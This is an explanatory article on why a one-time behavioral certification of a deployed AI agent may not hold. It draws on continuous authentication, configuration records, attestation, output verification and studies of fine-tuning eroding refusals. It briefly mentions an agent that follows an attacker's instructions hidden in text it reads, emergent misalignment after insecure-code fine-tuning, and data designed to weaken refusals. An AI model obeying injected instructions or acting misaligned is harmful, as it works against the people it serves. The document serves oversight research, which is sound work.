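# Why a one-time behavioral certification of an AI model may not hold after deployment

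## What a behavioral certification claims, and how continuous authentication works

A behavioral certification is a statement, based on tests, that an AI model in a stated configuration behaves within stated limits. The tests take days or weeks, but the model then stays in service for months. During that time, its operator may replace it with a newer model, connect it to new software or rewrite its instructions, and the company that hosts it may change how it runs. The certification describes the system as it was when tested, so nobody can tell from the test report whether it still describes the system in use.

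Computer security has an older version of this problem. A password check verifies who is at the keyboard at login, but the computer keeps trusting the session after that person leaves. Continuous authentication keeps checking the user after login. Much of its vocabulary and its way of counting errors also apply to AI systems, though the two problems differ in several important ways.

### The four parts of the claim

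A certification combines a configuration, a set of tests, a pass threshold and a date. The configuration is everything that shapes the tested behavior: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the serving software that runs them, the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks words, the system prompt (its standing instructions), its tools, its memory, any filters, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model prompts, calls its tools and connects its steps.

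This four-part division is a working definition, not an established standard. The nearest published proposal is the "Validity Passport" in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a record that links a model's behavioral profile to the model version, tools, memory policy, prompts and sampling settings that produced it. The record also includes the test scores with their confidence intervals and a time window with an expiry, but no pass threshold.

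Suppose an online retailer deploys a customer-service agent, a model that can use tools to look up orders and issue refunds as well as write replies. In January, an evaluator runs 400 scripted conversations in which a customer presses for a refund that company policy forbids. The agent passes if it grants no more than four of these refunds, or 1 percent. It grants three and passes.

In March the provider retires the model, and the retailer loads the same prompt and rules onto a successor. The agent keeps its name and instructions, but its configuration no longer matches the certificate. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied such swaps with three downloadable models and 5,760 test runs across 12 regulated domains. Each agent first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and then faced one. The stated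 answer was full compliance for all three models, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs of models and not measurably between others. The retailer therefore learns little by asking the new agent whether it will follow the refund policy.

The tests can lose their relevance even if the agent doesn't change. By May, some customers have learned to attach forged letters from the courier, and none of the 400 test conversations contains one. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the system and its surroundings now. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that was tested under assumptions about volatility and liquidity and then meets a severe market disruption. Its model, strategy, tools and credentials are unchanged, but the evidence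 no longer justifies letting it trade alone.

The pass threshold depends on how much the retailer is willing to lose. If the agent handles 500 pressured refund requests a day, a 1 percent limit allows five forbidden refunds a day. In July the retailer closes its telephone line, and such requests rise to 5,000 a day. The same limit now allows fifty forbidden refunds, which the retailer might not have accepted in January.

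The date is a slightly odd item on the list, because time alone does not change a model's weights. A frozen configuration given the same inputs behaves in December as it did in January, apart from replication variance, the difference between repeated runs of an unchanged configuration. Elapsed time matters mainly as a proxy for unrecorded changes, such as an edited prompt, a patch to the serving software or a new habit among customers.

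### Checking once and checking throughout

Login-time authentication verifies a user at the start of a session and assumes the same user remains. *What is continuous authentication?*, an IBM explainer by Chrystal R. China (2026), gives the standard counterexample, in which a worker walks away from an unlocked laptop in a café and a stranger sits down. Every technical sign of a legitimate session is still in place. *Session Management*, the official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires services to make users authenticate again at intervals. It permits, but does not require, "ongoing evaluation of session characteristics to detect possible fraud", and notes that some people call this continuous authentication. If this monitoring detects possible fraud, the service should ask for fresh proof of identity, end the session or notify support staff.

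A service can monitor some characteristics, such as typing rhythm, without interrupting the user. *Keystroke Dynamics* (Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, 2023) surveys this method. During enrolment, the user types while the software records how long each key stays down and how much time passes between keys, and the result is stored as a template. The software then compares later typing with the template and computes a match score. The session continues if the score meets a threshold.

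Two error rates measure how well continuous authentication works. The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate. Researchers summarize the two in a single number, the equal error rate, which is their value at the threshold where they are equal.

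### From enrolment to lockout

*Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system in detail. Enrolling a typist takes 10,000 digraphs (intervals between two consecutive key presses), or about an hour of continuous typing. For every key or pair of keys that occurs at least four times, the software keeps the whole distribution of durations, because typing times often cluster around two values and an average would fall between them, representing neither.

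When the user types again, the software looks up where each new duration falls in the stored distribution. Let F(x) be the share of stored durations no longer than the new duration x. The similarity s is F(x) if x lies at or below the median, and 1 − F(x) if it lies above, so s runs from 0 in the far tails to 0.5 at the median. Suppose the new time from "t" to "h" is longer than 30 percent of the stored ones. Then s is 0.30. A hesitant stranger's time, longer than 98 percent of them, gives 0.02. The score for N durations is the average of their square roots:

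S = (1/N) Σ √sᵢ

A typist whose timings still followed the stored distribution would average about 0.47, and someone whose timings repeatedly fell in its tails would score well below that. The software computes S for five kinds of timing and combines them into one weighted match score.

It then makes a decision after every 20 digraphs, or roughly 25 keystrokes. On a dataset of 148 people typing partly set and partly free text, Ayotte and colleagues compared three thresholds:

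| Threshold | Impostor blocks accepted | Genuine blocks rejected | Average keystrokes before an impostor's lockout | Average keystrokes before a false lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.4% | 49.0% | 26 | 51 |
| Equal error | 13.4% | 13.4% | 30 | 182 |
| Loose | 65.0% | 0.16% | 71 | 15,250 |

They prefer the loose setting because the check repeats. A stranger passes any single block of 25 keystrokes 65 percent of the time but has to keep passing, so the expected run before lockout is 25 / (1 − 0.65), or about 71 keystrokes, which takes under half a minute at ordinary typing speed. The account's owner is falsely locked out about once every 80 minutes of continuous typing.

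These averages make the system look somewhat better than it is. The formula assumes that each block has the same chance of passing, independent of the others, but a stranger who happens to type like the owner would pass block after block. Results also depend on the conditions in which people type. On a second dataset, which recorded 103 people's everyday typing with no set tasks, the loose setting locked out an impostor after an average of 113 keystrokes and the genuine user after an average of 3,483, which is less than 20 minutes of typing.

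Checking throughout a session is also generally harder than checking at login, since the user no longer types a known phrase. A two-stage system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reached an equal error rate of 3.77 percent on passwords at login and 10.05 percent on free typing afterwards, though the two figures come from different datasets. Comparisons between studies need even more care, because an error rate, like a certification, applies to the test that produced it. In *Common Evaluation Pitfalls in Touch-Based Authentication Systems* (2022), Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues collected swipes from 470 phone users over 31 days and showed that common choices in test design could together shift the equal error rate by 8.9 percentage points. One such choice is to build the template from samples scattered across the whole month,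 which gives the system data recorded after some of the samples it is tested on.

### Drift and takeover

A match score can fall because of drift, in which the legitimate user's behavior gradually changes, or because of a takeover, in which another party gains control while the session appears unchanged.

Keystroke authentication can become less accurate within weeks. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 fixed passwords every week for eight weeks and tested four matching methods. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6 to 27.2 percent across the methods when the template and sample came from the same week, and from 25.5 to 37.1 percent when they were seven weeks apart. Decision error rose for every method, by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a week. In the fifth week, a COVID-19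 lockdown moved the typists from university computers to their own, which added a small but detectable amount of error unrelated to their habits.

An intruder can take over a device in a moment, so the useful measure is how long they keep control. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, simulated takeovers by splicing video of one person using a device onto video of another. Their software kept a running trust score based on the face in view and locked the device when the score fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it locked out the genuine user in 22.3 percent of recordings and took 9 seconds to lock out an intruder. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced false lockouts to 8.3 percent but increased the time to lock out an intruder to 20 seconds.

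One threshold has to both tolerate changes in the user and reject impostors, because the score measures only distance from the template, not its cause. If the operator loosens the threshold so that a tired or slowly changing user can keep working, a competent impostor gets the same leeway. The speed of a change is a useful but unreliable clue, since an injured hand changes typing overnight and a patient impostor can change it slowly. Mattukat and Lichter (2026), in *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, treat this as a persistent tension in the design of such systems. Updating the template as the user changes helps somewhat but, as they point out, raises the question of how to tell honest gradual change from gradual deception.

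### The same terms for a deployed model

Research on AI agents already uses some of this vocabulary. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an agent's behavioral fingerprint as a set of measurements over a time window, such as its refusal rate and response time over 30 days, which can be compared with the behavior declared in its documentation. In one example, the documentation specifies responses within 200 milliseconds, but the agent takes 220. As with keystrokes, the measurement shows a mismatch but not its cause, which could be model drift, an overloaded server or malicious modification. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a case equivalent to the stranger in the café, in which an agent starts to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the text it reads while all its credentials remain valid.

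| Keystroke authentication | Deployed model | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | Certified configuration | Analogy |
| Enrolment | Certification tests, plus a recording of responses | Analogy |
| Template | Baseline, the recorded behavior | *Machine Psychometrics*, which repeats the same probes over time |
| A person's ordinary variation | Replication variance | Kang and colleagues |
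| Match score | Similarity of current responses to the baseline | Close to the fingerprint in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* |
| False reject | False alarm: a report of a change that did not happen | Analogy |
| False accept | Miss: a real change goes unreported | Analogy |
| Takeover | Another party directs the agent | Otsuka and colleagues |
| Lockout | Narrower powers, suspension or a safety re-test | Partly Shajari, who narrows an agent's powers when evidence lapses |

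The left-hand column follows ordinary usage in biometrics. The pairings marked as analogies are extrapolations, and security practice has no settled template for them. Mattukat and Lichter restrict their catalog to human users because they have not found consistent authentication patterns for anything else. Drift here means gradual change, whereas Kang and colleagues use "identity drift" for any change in behavior beyond replication variance after a model swap, even an abrupt one.

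### Where the comparison fails

Some of the differences make a model easier to check than a person. Security systems rely on typing rhythm, which is indirect evidence of who is typing, because nobody can inspect a person's identity directly. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who holds the file can compute its hash, a short string that will in practice differ if a single bit of the file does, and compare it with the hash of the certified weights. The retailer cannot do this itself because it reaches the model only through a provider's network address. A hash of the weights also leaves the prompt, the tools and the rest of the configuration unchecked.

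A keyboard session also involves only one person. Otsuka and colleagues stress that model weights can be copied and that hundreds of instances can run at once under one identity. If the retailer is running 300 copies of its agent and an update to the serving software has reached half of them, a probe (an input sent to compare the response with the baseline) may go to an unchanged copy. A match is therefore evidence from only a sample of the copies in service.

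Otsuka and colleagues argue that behavior cannot signal an agent's identity at all, because the same prompt may produce materially different actions on successive runs. This seems too strong. A typist's keystroke intervals also vary each time, and the method of Ayotte and colleagues works by comparing new timings with a whole distribution. The objection does apply to comparisons of single responses, and it means that evaluators need to measure how much responses vary between runs before drawing any conclusion from a mismatch.

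A more fundamental difference is that security systems look for intruders, but an agent's behavior can also change through an authorized update. When the retailer moved its agent to a new model in March, it made the change itself, through the proper account, for an ordinary business reason. An authentication system would enroll the successor and continue monitoring. Doing the same with the agent would make the new model's handling of refunds the baseline without testing whether it follows the policy.

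Continuous authentication checks whether the current user is still the same person, while a certification concerns whether behavior is acceptable. Showing that behavior hasn't changed establishes that it is acceptable only if the earlier tests still apply. If an update made the retailer's agent stricter, so that it refused every forbidden refund, the agent would no longer match its baseline but would pass the January tests by a wider margin than before. The unchanged agent that faces forged courier letters matches its baseline perfectly, yet it may be paying refunds on them every day.

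## Recording exactly what was tested

People can tell whether a certified agent has changed only if they know what the evaluator tested. A certificate that names only "the retailer's customer-service agent" gives them nothing to compare with the deployed agent. The first step is therefore to make a configuration record at certification, listing each part precisely enough for someone else to recreate the configuration or notice a substitution.

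The documents developers already publish don't include this much detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards (descriptive pages) of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Almost all the models had a card, and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the test protocol or the failures observed. A model card also can't describe the prompt and tools that a retailer adds later.

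### The configuration record

The table shows a completed record for the retailer's agent in January. The developer trains the model and serves it through an endpoint, a network address where the retailer sends requests.

| Field | January entry | Can the developer see it? | Can the retailer see it? | Can an outside auditor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dated model name; hash not disclosed | Yes | Name only | If the developer agrees |
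| Quantization | Not disclosed | Yes | No | If the developer agrees |
| Serving engine and hardware | Not disclosed | Yes | No | If the developer agrees |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed | Yes | Yes | If the retailer agrees |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text and hash | Yes, in each request | Yes | If the retailer agrees |
| Tools | Order lookup 2.3, refunds 1.8, with permissions | Descriptions only | Yes | If the retailer agrees |
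| Memory | Off; each conversation starts blank | Only what the retailer sends | Yes | If the retailer agrees |
| Scaffold | Release 3.1, hash of the code | No | Yes | If the retailer agrees |
| Filters | Retailer's card-number filter 1.2; developer's not disclosed | Its own | Its own | If both agree |

Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and the seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

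The record should include the "not disclosed" entries because they mark where a change could happen without the retailer noticing. If the system prompt has slots for the date and the customer's name, its hash will differ in every conversation, so the retailer should hash the template and record how the software fills the slots. A version number identifies a tool's code, but the tool may start returning different results even if the code stays the same.

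### What credentials leave out

The record is only a list of claims until someone can verify it. Agents already carry credentials, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that these authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as an access token or a certificate, and leave the weights and system prompt unverified. For example, the reference software for SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, issues a certificate after checking properties of the requesting process, such as the account it runs under and the hash of its software image. The retailer's agent could pass those checks even if the endpoint it calls serves a different model from the one tested.

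The argument describes current practice well, but credentials don't have to have this gap. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a proposed framework that writes a hash of the model's parameters into the identity document, so changing the parameters invalidates the identity. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that a credential's claims typically stay fixed while the agent's state changes. In its scheme, a verifier sends a fresh challenge and the agent must reply with evidence of its current condition, such as its context or workload.

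### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature on a file's hash shows who vouched for the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool for signing models. NVIDIA signs its models in the tool's format. It describes a single signature covering a list of hashes for the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Replacing any of these files makes the signature check fail.

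The check takes computing time and manual work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the largest models are a terabyte or more and that hashing time on ordinary processors grows in proportion to size. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers sign models, but enforcing the check when a server downloads one is still manual, so a valid signature in a model library doesn't show which file a server loaded.

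People often run a different file from the one that was signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 popular repositories of quantized models, which third parties often produce from a developer's full-precision weights. They asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. None of the repositories recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. When they tried to reproduce files from four repositories using the published information, none of the 4-bit files matched. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, seven of eight quantized files matched exactly.

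A full record of a quantized model includes the hash of the source weights, the conversion recipe, any calibration data, the build environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Whether a certification needs all of this depends on which file the evaluator tested. If it was the quantized file, that file's hash is enough to recognize it later. If it was the full-precision model, repeating the conversion can show that nobody tampered with the quantized copy, but conversion can change behavior even without tampering, so the copy needs its own tests.

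### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which file a server loaded. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a key tied to the hardware to sign a report containing hashes of the software it started.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a model endpoint this way. The hardware measures the core of the operating system, a startup program checks the disk, and an inference program with public source code hashes the weights when it loads them. The weights can stay secret, and the retailer could still confirm that the model name in its January record still refers to the same hash.

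A matching hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how they behave. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes running the tests inside secure hardware as well, so that the signed report ties the scores to the hash of the weights. Imamura's prototype did this for a security scan of a short program, not for a model. A developer could still run many such tests and publish only the favorable results, so Imamura advises the party relying on the result to specify the tests.

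Confidential computing slows a well-configured system only modestly. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip and lost 2.9 percent of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, but 15.4 percent with a single request. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the loss on newer chips at about 1 to 3 percent after tuning and 30 to 40 percent with unmodified software. They work at the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

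Imamura cites an attack on that protection, TEE.fail, that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the signing keys, which lets the attacker forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has when it hosts its own hardware, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the hardware that runs the tests. Attestation of the developer's server also does not cover the retailer's tools and scaffold, which run elsewhere.

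### Why identical weights give different outputs

Another way to check a server is to rerun the same inputs on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. The outputs usually don't match exactly, even when both machines hold identical weights.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at endpoints to server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The retailer's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at noon and at midnight. If two possible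 next words are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word). The model produced 80 different replies. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels were slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who used them only for the tests would be certifying a different serving engine from the one customers use.

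*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip types, software versions and compilers also affect outputs. When Cai and colleagues compared several commercial endpoints with their own copies of two models at temperature 0, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. Quantization also changes outputs, but by altering the stored weights, so a certification should treat it as a change of configuration even if the model keeps its name.

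### Checking outputs against the stated weights

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for this noise by measuring how far each output departs from the expected one. Its method, Token-DiFR, relies on a sampling procedure that many servers use. The model gives every possible token a score ℓ, then the server adds random noise g multiplied by the temperature T and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines g, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it.

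The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's reply through a trusted copy of the model. At each position it compares the token v that it would have picked with the token c that the provider returned:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

If the tokens match, δ is zero. If rounding flipped a near-tie between tokens with totals of 9.31 and 9.30, δ is 0.01. If the second total were 6.10 instead, δ would be 3.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

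In the experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Compressing the model's short-term cache to 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier needs only one pass over the finished text, which takes less compute than generating it.

The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and, unless the temperature is 0, the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the customer of a closed model never has all of these. The retailer therefore can't use the method, but the developer could, or an auditor with access from the developer. Signed outputs, which Sharif proposes in a draft internet specification, would be easier for the retailer to check, but *FlashProve-Next* objects that the signature comes from the party whose honesty is in question.

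Customers who see only text have weaker ways to check which model produced it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's replies from those of its quantized versions, and accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When asked about their size or quantization, the models answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Statistical fingerprints can detect some changes from text alone. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by showing that a computation used particular weights without revealing them. However, the most efficient full system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a server takes to process the prompt, and the proof covers a simplified integer version of the model.

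### Measuring replication variance

None of these checks shows how much the agent's test results vary when nothing has changed. The evaluator can measure this by running the whole test twice at certification and comparing the runs conversation by conversation. Suppose the second January run also ends with three forbidden refunds, but only one is in the same conversation as before. The two runs then disagree on four of the 400 conversations, or 1 percent. If a run in May disagrees with a January run on five conversations, the retailer has little reason to suspect a change, but it would have good reason if they disagreed on forty.

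The same applies to the pass threshold. Suppose the agent's true rate of forbidden refunds is 0.75 percent, as both runs suggest, and the conversations are independent. An unchanged agent would then have about an 18 percent chance of making five or more forbidden refunds in 400 conversations and failing its own certification test. A retailer who didn't know this might blame the failure on a harmless software update.

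Benchmark scores have the same problem. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model four times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It averaged 65.4 percent with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, while a version quantized to 8 bits averaged 61.6 percent. The 3.8-point gap is smaller than the original model's spread, so one lower score would not reveal the quantization. The 8-bit version's scores did not vary at all, so its four runs may not have been independent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the spread was about 0.2 points and the gap was 0.5, which makes the same change easier to detect.

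Two runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, and they will probably understate it if they take place minutes apart on a quiet server. The evaluator should spread repeated runs over busy and quiet hours and, where possible, over the types of chip the provider uses. Karvonen and colleagues similarly set their threshold by pooling honest runs from two types of chip. With the wider pool, however, the averaged score for one model could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

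Evaluators also have to decide which variations count as the same configuration. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest implementation of that model departed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and they left that implementation out of their main pool. An evaluator who makes a similar choice should note it in the configuration record, because it determines which later differences count as a change.

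## Re-testing after fine-tuning, weight updates or a change of model

A changed hash shows that the weights are different, but not how the agent's behavior has changed. Weights mainly change when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on examples of a task), the developer releases a new version, or the operator moves the agent to another model. Whoever makes the change usually has a narrow goal, such as a better writing style or a lower bill, and isn't thinking about the other behavior the certification covers.

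Suppose that in April the retailer fine-tunes its agent on 8,000 transcripts from its best human staff, so that it writes the way they do. This could weaken the agent's refusals even though the transcripts contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the first prominent evidence of this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before.

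### Why training changes behavior it doesn't target

A model uses largely the same weights to discuss deliveries, do arithmetic and refuse a dangerous request. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights, θ, to make the example answers more likely:

maximize Σ log p_θ(answer | question)

The fine-tuning objective sums over only the training examples. If none of them calls for a refusal, the objective does not reward the model for continuing to refuse, and training can overwrite that behavior.

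Researchers disagree about how closely refusal is tied to other abilities. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that locates safety in a small subspace of the weights, and other work that finds no clean separation between safety and capability. If the two can't be cleanly separated, protecting refusals by shielding part of the weights will also restrict what the model can learn.

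Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training. They first made two altered copies of a model, one trained on harmful answers and one trained to prefer safe answers. The difference between each copy and the original gives a direction V. At every training step t they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

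Here θ₀ is the original weights and θₜ is the weights at step t. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while p(t) rose to 6. After that, the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

If this pattern is general, a mild result from one fine-tune is weak evidence about the next. The retailer's agent might pass its tests in April and fail after a similar round of training in June, because the second round starts from weights that the first round has already changed.

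Training can also teach a model to stop refusing, even when the examples are harmless. Models sometimes decline an innocent request because its wording resembles a dangerous one. If the training data pairs such requests with helpful answers, the model learns to answer them. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained this way also answer harmful requests. Its dataset paired harmless requests that models tended to refuse with ordinary answers, and a content filter flagged none of the examples.

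Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests averaged 2.82 on a harm scale from 1 to 5 after training on this data, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers. The model still refused about as many everyday instructions as before (3.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent), so a check on normal requests would not have revealed the change. In a smaller experiment, the model complied with 5 percent of harmful requests when it could fit the training examples by learning to discount a surface cue, and with 69 percent when it could not.

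Wang, Hu and colleagues designed their data to cause this effect, and the retailer's transcripts would be much milder. But the transcripts could naturally contain similar examples if the staff calmly answer questions about drain cleaner or kitchen knives that a cautious model would decline. Screening the transcripts for harmful content would not find these exchanges. The retailer could find them by running the questions through the model before training and noting which ones it refuses.

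Narrow training can also have broad effects when the examples are bad. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to a range of unrelated questions, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. A tester who checked only the new model's code would have missed those answers.

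Fraser and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on the content of the training data or results from any fine-tuning. They had a small Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. It became far less harmful than it did when trained on human-written answers, and one pass through its own Dolly answers even made it slightly safer than the original. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from content or style that differs from what the model would have written. The retailer, however, wants its transcripts to teach the model a different style.

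### Measured effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on MedMCQA, a medical exam, fell slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent, and it began to answer questions such as how to synthesize illegal substances. A hospital that tested only the new model's medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

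They also fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of data, none of it intentionally harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
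| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The subject of the training data poorly predicted the size of the drop, since the same coding data barely changed one model's refusal rate but removed most of another's refusals. Refusal rates also depended on the test used. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 percent of the requests in the HarmBench test set but only 22.1 percent of those in AdvBench.

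Each figure comes from a single training run, and results can differ between runs. Fraser and colleagues evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model), repeating each training setup with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, models trained identically except for the seed fulfilled from 73 to 82 percent of 440 unsafe requests. A change as small as those in the math column could therefore disappear or reverse in another run, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

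Fine-tuning on even ordinary tasks can weaken a model's refusals. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review is positive. The average success rate of harmful requests rose from 32.21 percent before fine-tuning to 39.91 percent afterwards. A second automated grader counted far fewer successes on one of the models, but its count also rose after fine-tuning. For a small Qwen model trained on news stories, the success rate on one set of requests rose from 45.8 to 68.5 percent.

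The strongest evidence about specialized models comes from comparing each with the general model it was built from. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Japanese conversations in which a user works toward an unethical medical request over three turns. Automated graders scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, the medical model built from it, averaged 4.50. At 32 billion parameters the gap was wider, with 6.40 for the general model and 4.85 for the medical one. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, so a test with single questions would have missed much of the unsafe behavior.

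Behaviors other than refusal can also get worse after fine-tuning. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested models on cases in which the patient contradicts the clinical evidence, for example by denying that they drink despite blood tests that point to alcohol. Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3 percent of its initially correct judgments under this pressure, and a medically fine-tuned version abandoned 50 percent. The test had only 40 cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The retailer's certification checks for a similar weakness by having test customers press the agent to give up a correct decision.

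Shen and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen3-32B quantized to 4 bits reversed only 5.3 percent of its correct judgments on the same test, a smaller share than GPT-5. But it was poor at picking out the relevant facts from a noisy account, and they argue that it looked stable because it missed the contradictions instead of resisting them. They did not test the full-precision Qwen3-32B, so their results don't show how much of this weakness came from quantization. A tester should still check that a model understands the pressure before giving it credit for resisting.

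### Tests that miss the damage

A general safety test may show little change even when behavior in the agent's own field has deteriorated. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But when they prompted it to break fair-lending rules, the share of responses that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent, and the assistant no longer refused any of the prompts.

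Before fine-tuning, the assistant refused only 8.3 percent of those prompts, so it wasn't safe then either. A tester who ran the fair-lending test only after fine-tuning could have blamed the training for a problem that was mostly there already. Testers need to run the same tests on both sets of weights, under the same settings.

Weight updates meant to repair a model's safety also need testing, because they can make it worse. In the clinical case, a patch that took 4.3 seconds to apply brought HarmBench refusals back up from 57.5 to 72.0 percent without reducing medical accuracy. Another patch, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5 percent and medical accuracy to 20.7 percent.

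### Cases where fine-tuning did no harm

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

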